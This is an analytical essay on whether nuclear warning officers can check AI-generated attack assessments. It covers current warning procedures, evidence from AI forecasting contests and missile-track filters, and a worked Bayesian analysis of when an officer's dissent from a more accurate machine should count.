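# Superhuman nuclear warning assessments that human officers cannot independently check

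## How a nuclear warning is checked today, and what an uncheckable one would be

Nuclear early warning means finding out whether another state has launched nuclear weapons or is about to. The United States and the Soviet Union built their warning systems during the Cold War, and China has since added its own large radars and infrared satellites. Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and directs its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of about 250 ground, air and space systems in American NC3. These systems mainly serve the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

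Warning officers have always depended on machines to detect distant missile launches, and they have had ways to test the machines' output. Artificial intelligence could make some of those tests impractical. A future system might assess an attack more accurately than the officers who oversee it, but work too fast, use too much data or reason too obscurely for them to verify the result before a decision is due. No government has disclosed such a system. Whether officers should accept its assessments, and how much of their own judgment they would still exercise if they did, depends first on how they check warnings now.

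Tactical warning is notice that missiles have been launched. Strategic warning is a judgment, hours to months ahead, that an adversary is preparing to attack. A warning assessment is a stated judgment of either kind, made by a person or a machine.

### How a warning travels

The fullest public description of the American procedure is a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) warns that newer equipment and rules may have replaced parts of it, but considers the basic design as relevant as ever.

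A ballistic missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, and satellites can detect the heat of the exhaust. Global Zero (2020), a nuclear disarmament group, estimated that satellites first detect a Russian launch after about one minute. The data go to a control station at Buckley, Colorado, where crews merge them into an event report. STRATCOM splits the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the event's location and direction whether it threatens American interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer link or voice.

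Each of these steps will sometimes produce an erroneous report. Commanders can adjust how often this happens, but STRATCOM says "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles in a regional war, they accept more false reports in exchange for speed, a policy they call assured warning. For an attack on North America, STRATCOM requires information that is timely, accurate and unambiguous. Hayes doubts that real sensor data often meet that standard. He also points out that regional and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, so one fault could affect both.

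Ground radars, including American ones in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, supply a second measurement. A radar measures the echo of its own radio waves, so sunlight that looks like a rocket plume to a heat sensor need not affect it. But it cannot see far over the horizon, so it detects a missile from another continent minutes after a satellite does. Requiring two physically different kinds of evidence is called dual phenomenology. As Richter and Tom (2026) summarise the American rule in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, two different information sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. Coverage need not be complete, since STRATCOM rates a type of sensor green once it covers 75 percent of the threat area.

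Officers at the warning centre correlate the reports and make a recommendation to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. That commander assesses whether North America is under attack, and STRATCOM's commander takes over if a responsible command cannot make its assessment. Most events end well before this point. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missile launches in a quiet shift at Buckley, compared with hundreds on some days of recent wars. He also reproduces a count from a 1985 naval thesis, in which only six of the events that officers conferred about in the years it covers reached a threat assessment conference.

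### How many minutes remain

Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. If the president wants to fire before the warheads land, detection, assessment, the decision and the launch must all happen in that time. The service's analysts put the president's share at less than ten minutes, and the service repeated the figure in its 2024 *Defense Primer*. This share is the decision time, the minutes between a warning and the last moment a leader can act on it.

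Other estimates are shorter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best to weigh options after officers had established that an attack was under way and ruled out a false alarm. According to an NTI article, launch procedures take about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for assessment, briefing and decision. Russian leaders may have even less time. The physicist Theodore Postol estimated that their radar would give seven to eight minutes' warning of an American submarine-launched attack, a third to a quarter of what American leaders would get, and attributed the shorter warning to the limits of Russia's warning satellites (Postol, 2022).

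These figures all rest on the assumption that the leader means to launch before impact. The United States keeps that option, which officials call launch under attack, but nothing obliges a president to use it, as defenders of the current posture argue in a Council on Foreign Relations account of launch authority. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) went further and proposed letting the president order a delayed response, called "decide under attack", to reduce the danger of acting on a false warning. During the delay, however, an attack could wreck land-based missiles and, more seriously, the command system itself. Decision time therefore depends on both physics and doctrine, and a state that can wait has a way to check a warning that a state in a hurry lacks.

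### What officers can check against

An independent check tests an assessment without relying on the system that produced it. An officer today has roughly four such checks. The most formal is confirmation by a second kind of sensor. Stereo coverage, in which two satellites view the same plume from different angles, is a weaker version of this check. It improves the estimate of where the missile is, but both satellites measure heat, so a heat source that resembles a launch could mislead both.

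An officer can also go back to the raw data, or to the people who collect them. If data lines or central computers fail, crews at sensor sites can pass readings by voice, so the warning centre can get them without relying on its own software. Hayes believes some centres also use "walkers", staff who probably move between consoles to reconcile what the separate screens show.

Political context is a less exact test. If a reported attack comes when tensions are low, or is too small to achieve anything, an officer has a reason to doubt it that sensors cannot provide. Finally, officers can wait a few minutes for radar to detect the missiles a satellite has reported. If it does not, the alarm was probably false. Officers used several of these tests during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

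The 1979 false alarm, which began when a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer, shows why warnings need independent checks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape reproduces the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside that data to spot the error. Lin's argument holds if the tape enters upstream of the AI. An AI connected directly to each radar and satellite would have found nothing there to match the tape, but it would still need an outside check for faults in those inputs.

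### What exactly a warning claims

"We are under attack" bundles together several claims, and they are not equally easy to check.

The easiest claim to check in a warning is that a missile was launched. Launches give off a strong heat signature and happen daily, so officers can learn what real ones look like and later find out which reports were right. But an AI system might detect a faint launch in data that looks like noise to a trained analyst, who could then do little except wait for data from another sensor.

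The next claim to check is that the missile is heading for the officers' own country. After its engines stop, a ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, and a short stretch of radar track is enough to calculate roughly where it will land. An AI system could try to forecast the target earlier, while the engines are still burning and before any radar has detected the missile. Warnings of cruise missiles and bombers are even harder to check, because these give off little heat and do not follow predictable arcs. Richter and Tom conclude that dual phenomenology is difficult to maintain for them. One Chinese commentator they cite admits that human analysts cannot keep up with the volume of satellite images needed to follow stealth aircraft. If a machine analyzed those images instead, nobody would have looked at most of the evidence.

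The claim that the missile carries a nuclear warhead is different, because neither the infrared satellites nor the radars measure what is inside. Many cruise missiles and aircraft can carry either a conventional or a nuclear payload, and a Chinese expert quoted in the same study says it is virtually impossible to tell which kind a Tomahawk cruise missile is carrying once it is in the air. American satellites can detect a nuclear detonation, but that settles the question only afterwards. A machine might infer the payload beforehand from the launching unit, the type of missile and earlier activity at storage sites. Officers could consider whether the inference sounded plausible, but they would have no instrument to test it.

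It is even harder to tell whether an attack is deliberate, because an accident, an unauthorised launch or a test that went astray can look the same on a screen. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the understanding of politics and military context needed to decide whether one is a genuine threat. A system that also drew on intercepted messages and troop movements might narrow that gap. Lin objects that machine learning finds correlations and cannot by itself explain why something happened, and an officer asking about intent needs that kind of explanation.

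The last claim is that an attack is coming soon. There may be no missile to detect yet. STRATCOM defines strategic warning as coming minutes to days, or longer, before hostilities, and expects it to come from intelligence sources. Officers have more time to check this claim but less evidence to check it against. If the attack does not come, the forecast may have been wrong, or the adversary may have changed its mind, perhaps because the warned side reacted. The ground truth, meaning the later established fact used to score an assessment, is then missing or ambiguous. A machine's advantage would also be hardest to verify for this claim, because it would come from finding weak patterns across more reports than any team could read.

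### What AI does in warning systems now

Public accounts of AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) seem to contradict one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a 2025 workshop whose participants broadly agreed that AI was already part of some NC3 systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Much of the difference lies in what they count as AI. The workshop's example of current American use is "classic AI", which follows rules that programmers wrote by hand and combines data for tactical warning. According to the same report, the United States is probably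 exploring machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from data. Lin is the most cautious, holding that nobody outside government knows how any particular state uses AI for any particular command purpose.

Agahi describes the existing American systems as semi-automated, with operators who interpret what the equipment detects, and reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, think the integration of cutting-edge AI has very likely already begun. They point out that STRATCOM's commander called AI "central" to NC3 modernisation in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are working with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The commander's statement is relevant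 to warning because it covers data processing and decision support. The laboratory work, as they describe it, involves research tasks and evaluating nuclear risks, so it is weak evidence about warning centres.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has requested software to fuse satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified reports on space and missile threats. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026. The office wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, ideally two, and patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". The alerts should carry confidence scores and work in any setup, from an analyst handling each one to a fully automated process. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presented the project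 as help for overworked missile-defence crews. The project is only a request, and its stated subject is missile threats in general rather than nuclear command, but it shows that a defence ministry is openly seeking analysis that its own analysts could not reproduce.

### When no check can be finished in time

Suppose a government had a warning system that was more accurate than its officers over a large set of cases. The system would be superhuman on average, but any particular alarm could still be wrong. Its assessment is uncheckable if officers cannot complete any independent check before the decision is due. The problem arises when a system has a good average record, officers cannot check its assessment, and a leader must either act or lose the chance to. An accurate system is simply a better instrument if officers can test its results, and an unreliable system that nobody can test should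 not be used at all.

Officers may be unable to check for three quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar reason officers cannot check a warning is lack of time. The radar report that would confirm or refute it will arrive too late. Shanahan raises the same concern about the preparation of intelligence, because leaders in a real crisis may have no time to ask how AI shaped the analysis in front of them. More time to decide would solve this problem, whether it came from faster sensors, forces that could survive an attack, or a doctrine of waiting.

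Officers can lack access to the evidence however much time they have. Richter and Tom's study of China gives the best worked example. Chinese researchers have published methods that use machine learning to combine several sensors' measurements of a target into a single verdict. Fusion reduces the effect of errors in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails. But a commander who receives only the fused verdict may no longer be able to tell whether satellite and radar each detected the missile or whether one strong signal carried the result. Dual phenomenology is then met in name only, at best. Richter and Tom say outsiders cannot judge with high confidence whether China requires two sources. They say separate algorithms that each assess one type of sensor could be a safeguard, but they see little sign of this in Chinese writing. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for "data provenance", a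 record of where each input came from, which would address the same weakness.

The inability to follow the system's reasoning is the hardest of the three to fix. Lin explains that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot turn into understandable rules by inspecting them. An officer with a full day and every sensor log might still not see why the system reached its conclusion. A confidence score does not help much, because the same system produces it. The Defense Innovation Unit wants systems to find patterns beyond human analysis but also asks for "transparent reasoning", and these two requests are in tension. A vendor may be able to satisfy both if people can verify a pattern they could never have found, but that has to be shown case by case.

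Officers checking a warning that a missile is on its way are usually limited by time. If the warning is that an attack is coming next week, they may have days to check it, but they lack either the underlying reports or the means to weigh thousands of them together. A tool that gives officers extra minutes would therefore help with the first kind of warning but hardly at all with the second.

Specialists have begun to discuss this problem. On 27 February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, which funded the event, brought 30 people from government, universities and policy organisations to an unclassified workshop in Washington. Presenters were more concerned about AI outputs that support a rapid decision without human validation than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure. Participants knew of no official process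 or metric for judging proposals to put more AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some feared that AI meant to lengthen decision time would shorten it, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions.

The rating summarizes expert opinion, and the report says the ranking held "notionally". It also combines haste with the impossibility of validation, so it gives no guidance on a slow forecast that nobody can validate. Participants counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses, apparently because they had today's hand-written rules in mind, and they saw more risk when they considered generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Their discussion of errors mostly concerned AI that is unreliable or open to manipulation. A system that outperforms the officers who cannot check it is a harder case, and the ranking does not settle what an officer should do with its advice.

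## Track records: how close AI is to outperforming warning analysts

An officer has good reason to prefer a machine's assessment only if the machine is right more often than the officer. No public study compares an AI system with warning officers on real warnings, so the evidence is indirect. The evidence on strategic warning comes mainly from contests in which AI systems and skilled people forecast the same kinds of world events. For tactical warning, it comes from software that sorts missile tracks and from the launches that satellites have detected in recent wars.

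### How contests score a forecast

Most forecasting research uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a ceasefire will last the month. If it lasts, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it collapses, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

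ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known forecasting contest between AI systems and expert humans. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from statistical series, including a database of armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions about one-off events, taken from sites where people bet or post forecasts. Since March 2026 the institute has converted Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 percent and an uninformed guess scores 50 percent, according to Epoch AI.

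AI forecasts are compared with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

### AI against expert forecasters

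AI has likely caught up with superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark, and quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best model on the benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put its Brier score at 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081, and projected parity for late 2026. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, a little earlier than projected. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Cassi was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

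This comparison is weak because the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their scores with those of AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

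A bigger problem for warning is that forecasters on the benchmark's market questions see the market's own price, which already sums up what many other people think. An intelligence service trying to work out whether an adversary is secretly preparing an attack has no well-informed market to consult. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than someone who copied the price, and none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. The institute ran its own basic models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 on the index with it and 51.5, barely better than guessing, without it. The leading entries would probably lose less, because they use search tools that those models lacked. The superforecasters saw the price too, and only 57 of their market questions have been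 resolved.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a fairer contest in which professionals and AI "bots" answer the same questions in the same months, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. It compares the two groups as teams, with zero meaning a tie and a negative number meaning the professionals won. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives margins of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 for the four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the margin was −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The ten professionals were still slightly ahead of the best bots, but chance could explain the difference. Nine of the ten also beat every bot individually.

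The bots did better than the professionals on the 21 numeric questions but worse on the 63 yes-or-no questions, the form a warning question takes. Metaculus cautions against reading much into such small samples.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things such as the price of Brent crude, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and new restrictions on data centres. They scored more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. But the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup's questions extend only four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*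 (2026) compares such wins to exhibition results. Its author works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, and so had little reason to play them down.

AI forecasts about as well as the best humans on public questions a few months ahead, and it may have passed them since. The same author also estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. That speed alone could matter for strategic warning, because an intelligence service could update thousands of forecasts every day. But the people in these contests worked from public information. A warning system would have to outperform analysts who read intercepted messages and classified imagery, and no published contest has tested that.

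### Rare and abrupt events

Nuclear warning is about an event that almost never happens. None of these analyses scores rare, abrupt events separately, and a good average can hide failure on them. For example, if an attack comes in one of 1,000 weeks, a forecaster who says 0 percent every week has an average Brier score of 0.0010. A second forecaster, who says 30 percent in ten tense weeks, including the week of the attack, and 0 percent in the rest, scores 0.0013. Most defence ministries would much prefer the second forecaster, but her score is worse because the weeks without an attack dominate the average.

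Forecasting contests also favor predictions that little will change. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100 percent, so the crowd had nearly settled them already. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sound for winning a tournament but bad in the week before a surprise attack. None of the bots given that instruction reached the top ten in spring 2026. Other bots may handle sudden change better, but the published scores do not show whether they do.

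Warning also involves conditional questions, such as whether an adversary will attack if a government puts its bombers on alert, and whether the adversary will attack if the government does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse on conditional ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions and were preparing a new test.

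Another doubt is whether AI can understand an opponent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, allow that AI might make nuclear decisions more rational, but warn that its uneven abilities could lead it to miss things people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argued in 2018 that an AI programmed to treat both sides as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Payne's example fits today's forecasting systems poorly, because they learn from human writing and do not follow a fixed theory of rational behaviour. The broader worry about uneven abilities remains, because a strong average reveals little about which cases a system gets wrong.

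### Machine learning on missile tracks

In tactical warning, the best-documented use of machine learning is Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a US Space Force article, reports that crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A Space Force team proposed the software, which compares dozens of features of each track and labels it real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real one.

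The published numbers are hard to reconcile. At 1,200 false alarms to one real event, 6,500 events a month would include about five real ones, yet Hayes reports six to 20 launches in a single quiet shift at Buckley. "False alarms" here probably means raw tracks that crews or computers quickly dismiss, not warnings that reach a commander. The trial's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Sodders doesn't say how many real tracks the sample contained. At the operational ratio, it would have contained only about 80, too few to rule out a miss rate of a few percent. Even after an 80 percent cut, crews would face about 240 false tracks for each real event.

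Accounts also differ on what the filter does with a doubtful track. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the filter would send a track it rated unlikely to be a missile to a human operator, who would decide. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see. Operators can catch a wrongly rejected missile only if the software still shows them the track. Stengel added that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared, so the filter is weakest on a missile that nobody has seen before.

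*New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) reported that Northrop's filter would begin operational use in 2025, on data from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American missile-warning satellites. The Space Force has since accepted other new processing software, which its *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone* describes as more automated, though that does not necessarily mean it uses machine learning.

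The Defense Innovation Unit's September 2026 request goes well beyond filtering. The unit wants software that can tell closely spaced objects apart, which it admits existing tools struggle to do, and attribute an event to a particular actor or platform. In February it had sought sensors that could distinguish decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. The unit will favor vendors who can show gains in speed and accuracy over existing baseline systems, but those gains would not show whether the software beats the officers who use it. The unit also wants the software to update its models of weapons' performance in real time, so the version used in a crisis would differ from the one that earned the track record.

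Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire both worked on nuclear policy in the US government. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, McGuire expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, and Vaddi suggests that faster detection could give a president time to make a more prudent decision. Both would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person.

### What recent wars let anyone score

Until recently, satellites mostly detected tests, space launches and fairly small wars, but they now detect far more. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) quotes a Space Force general as saying that the missile warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. The war with Iran added more in 2026. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reported that the head of US Space Command considered American systems effective at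 detecting Iranian launches quickly. *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (Anews, 2026) reported that American airmen went through 1,200 "Alarm Red" conditions, which signal that an attack is imminent or under way.

Missile launches are valuable for testing warning systems because the outcome is known within minutes, when the missile lands or an interceptor hits it. Analysts can then measure the share of launches a system detected, how many seconds it took to raise an alert, its error in predicting the impact point and how many false alarms it raised.

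The Space Force has already learned from such comparisons. Iran fired about 300 missiles and drones at Israel on 13 April 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. In the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*, General Schiess admitted that warning that night "wasn't good enough" because it was delayed. Crews then built new training scenarios and upgraded their software. When Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October, crews had much better data and longer warning, one officer said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Even Better'*. This is the crews' own account, but anyone with the records could check it.

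Even the number of launches can be disputed. Iran said it fired 200 missiles in its October salvo, and Israel counted 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that 20 missiles may have failed soon after launch, before they rose high enough above the mountains for Israeli radar to detect them. American satellites probably detected all 200. An analyst who took the Israeli count as ground truth would mark 20 correct detections as false alarms.

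A nuclear attack would also look different from these salvos. Iran's missiles flew regional distances from a closely watched country and carried conventional warheads. Missiles attacking the United States would fly thousands of miles from silos or submarines, perhaps with decoys and perhaps after sabotage of the warning system. Long-range tests and space launches show how individual large rockets behave, but not how hundreds look when they fly at once and an opponent is trying to deceive the sensors.

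### What has never received ground truth

A warning's claims about launch and trajectory are the easiest to check in the moment, and they are also the ones analysts can score afterwards. The rest of the warning has much less of a track record.

The ability to identify a missile's payload is hard to judge from the available record, because every missile fired in these wars carried a conventional warhead. A program that always answered "conventional" would have been right every time without being able to recognise a nuclear warhead.

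Researchers can score judgments about intent in conventional war because governments often announce their attacks or admit to an accident. They can also score forecasts of an attack days or weeks ahead when war breaks out, but this gives only a handful of cases a decade, mostly between states very unlike the nuclear powers.

No early-warning system has ever observed a nuclear attack, so every alarm about one has been false. Decades of operation can show how often a system raises false alarms, but not how often it would recognise a real attack. The Defense Innovation Unit favours vendors who can use synthetic data to evaluate future threats. Simulated attacks could fill part of the gap, though they include only what their designers expect an attacker to do.

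### How far a good record carries over

A supporter of AI warning can reply that much of this does not matter, because most of the assessment rests on physical claims that can be proven. A missile has the same kind of engine plume and follows the same laws of motion whether or not it carries a nuclear warhead. If a well-tested system detects 300 launches from an adversary's missile fields on course for one's own silos, nobody needs a separate track record on nuclear payloads to conclude what is happening. The supporter can add that no living officer has assessed a real nuclear attack either. Officers have also practised on exercises and false alarms, and they get tired and frightened. If neither officers nor AI have been tested on a real attack, it seems reasonable to prefer whichever does better on everything that can be tested.

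Past performance is a limited test because an opponent chooses how to attack. Iran had no need to disguise its launches, and weather and sunlight are not deliberate attempts at deception. A state planning a first strike would study the warning system and look for cases outside its training. A rival might also try to provoke a false alarm. A system could therefore have an excellent record on thousands of ordinary launches and fail on the one designed to defeat it. Officers can be deceived too, but they can draw on information outside the sensor data, such as a telephone call or the knowledge that a training exercise is running. An AI proven on launches and trajectories has outperformed officers at measurement, but they may still be better at judging what the measurements mean.

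Which argument is stronger depends on the attack. For a large salvo from known launch sites, the system's track record on physical events supports most of the assessment, and a system that had proved itself on many launches, including long-range ones, would deserve considerable trust. For a single missile, an ambiguous cruise missile or a forecast of an attack next week, most of the assessment concerns payload or intent, which that record hardly covers. Proven accuracy would therefore help least with warnings of small or strange attacks, which a leader would be most tempted to doubt.

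## When an officer should defer: what probability and stakes imply

Even if a warning system were more accurate than the officers who oversee it, and everyone accepted its record, an officer who doubted one of its alarms could still be right not to defer. Whether she is right depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, what her doubt is based on, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Probability theory offers a way to combine these factors, as an invented case shows.

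In this case the machine is right 99.9 percent of the time and the officer 99 percent, whether or not an attack is under way. The machine misses one of every 1,000 real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 cases without an attack. The officer makes each kind of mistake ten times as often. Their errors are independent, so an error by the machine makes the officer no more likely to err on the same case. Nobody has published figures like these for a real nuclear warning system, and real ones would be less simple.

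### How much an alarm proves

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The odds before the evidence arrives are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the strength of the evidence: the probability of seeing it if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. The rule is then:

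posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The machine raises an alarm in 99.9 percent of attacks and 0.1 percent of quiet cases, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 999. The officer reports "no attack" in 1 percent of attacks and 99 percent of quiet cases, so that report has a likelihood ratio of 1/99. Because the machine's and the officer's errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is the product of the two.

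In the worst days of a war between nuclear powers, a leader might put the prior odds of an attack at 1 to 1. If the machine then raises an alarm and the officer sees no attack, the posterior odds are 999 × 1/99, or about 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. The officer should conclude that an attack is probably under way, although her own reading was that there was none. Her dissent still raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.1 percent to 9 percent.

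Even odds of an attack before the alarm are far too high for an ordinary day. If the chance was instead 1 in 1,000, an alarm from a machine that is right 99.9 percent of the time is as likely to be false as true. Among a million such cases, there are 1,000 attacks, and the machine detects 999 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 999,000 cases without an attack. If the officer reports no attack after an alarm, the probability of an attack falls to 1 percent.

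| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the machine's alarm alone | If the officer also reports an attack | If the officer reports no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99.999% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% | 99.99% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.001% |

When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the share of attacks the machine detects, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 1,000 and the machine detects every attack. If its false-alarm rate is also 1 in 1,000, the officer should be about 50 percent confident that a warning is real. If the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, she should be about 91 percent confident.

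A system that displays a probability instead of an alarm already contains a prior. Its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are no real ones. If half of the training cases were attacks, a reading of 99.9 percent would assume even prior odds, and at a prior of 1 in 1,000 the same evidence would support only 50 percent. An officer therefore needs to know which prior the system uses. She must also avoid counting evidence twice: if the system has already used reports of rising tension, she cannot raise her own prior because of that tension before combining it with the system's result.

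### Independence matters more than accuracy

The officer's dissent in the table is powerful because it rests on something other than the machine's evidence. But if an officer with no independent check distrusts computers and rejects one alarm in five whatever the facts, her "no attack" is equally probable whether the alarm is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of attack stays at 50 percent. Even a 99 percent record on cases she was able to check would be irrelevant to this one.

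A colleague of hers is right only 90 percent of the time but has a telephone line to a radar crew. His report of no attack has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, which lowers the probability of attack from 50 percent to 10 percent. His report changes the answer, while hers did not, even though she is more accurate. When officers dissent from a better predictor, the value of their dissent depends more on its independence than on their average accuracy.

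Most real officers would fall between these cases, because they and the machine would share some sensors. Suppose that half of the machine's false alarms come from something that also misleads the officer, such as a heat source that looks like a rocket plume on both displays. Her overall accuracy would barely change, since false alarms are so rare. At a prior of 1 in 1,000, her dissent would still lower the probability of an attack to about 2 percent. But her agreement would raise it to only about 66 percent, compared with 99 percent when their errors were independent. Shared sensors therefore weaken an officer's confirmation more than her dissent, and a leader may mistake her agreement with the machine for independent evidence.

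Probability theory gives an officer little reason to set her own reading against the machine's when she cannot check its assessment. But if an attack was very unlikely beforehand, she can accept the machine's evidence, trust its record completely, and still conclude that the alarm is probably false. She may also know something that changes the prior, for example that the supposed attacker's leader is visiting the officer's capital. That knowledge is evidence even though it doesn't test the sensors, and she should use it if the machine has not.

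### How sure a leader should be before launching

Whether to launch depends on the stakes as well as the probability of an attack. Suppose that failing to respond to a real attack causes 1 unit of harm and that a mistaken launch is 100 times worse. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected harm is p from holding fire and 100 × (1 − p) from launching. Launching is better only when p is greater than 100 × (1 − p), which requires odds above 100 to 1, or a probability above about 99 percent.

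With even prior odds, the machine's alarm alone passes that threshold, but if the officer dissents, the probability of an attack falls to 91 percent. She should still believe the machine, though her dissent should stop the launch. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, even an alarm that the officer independently confirms gives odds of 99 to 1, just short of the threshold. For the machine's alarm to justify a launch without confirmation, the prior probability of an attack would have to be about 9 percent or more.

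The ratio of 100 is an assumption, and people who accept the arithmetic can disagree about it. The threshold rises to 99.9 percent if a mistaken launch is 1,000 times worse than failing to respond, and drops to 91 percent if it is ten times worse. A launch would not stop the incoming warheads, so the loss from failing to respond is only what a prompt launch would have saved or achieved. Submarines that can ride out a first strike reduce that loss, though Lin warns that AI combined with advanced sensors might help an enemy find them. Defenders of prompt launch can answer that its main benefit is deterrence, which works before any alarm sounds and so does not appear in a calculation about a single alarm. That is a fair objection to using the formula to choose a nuclear posture, but a president facing one alarm still has to weigh a mistaken launch against a failure to respond.

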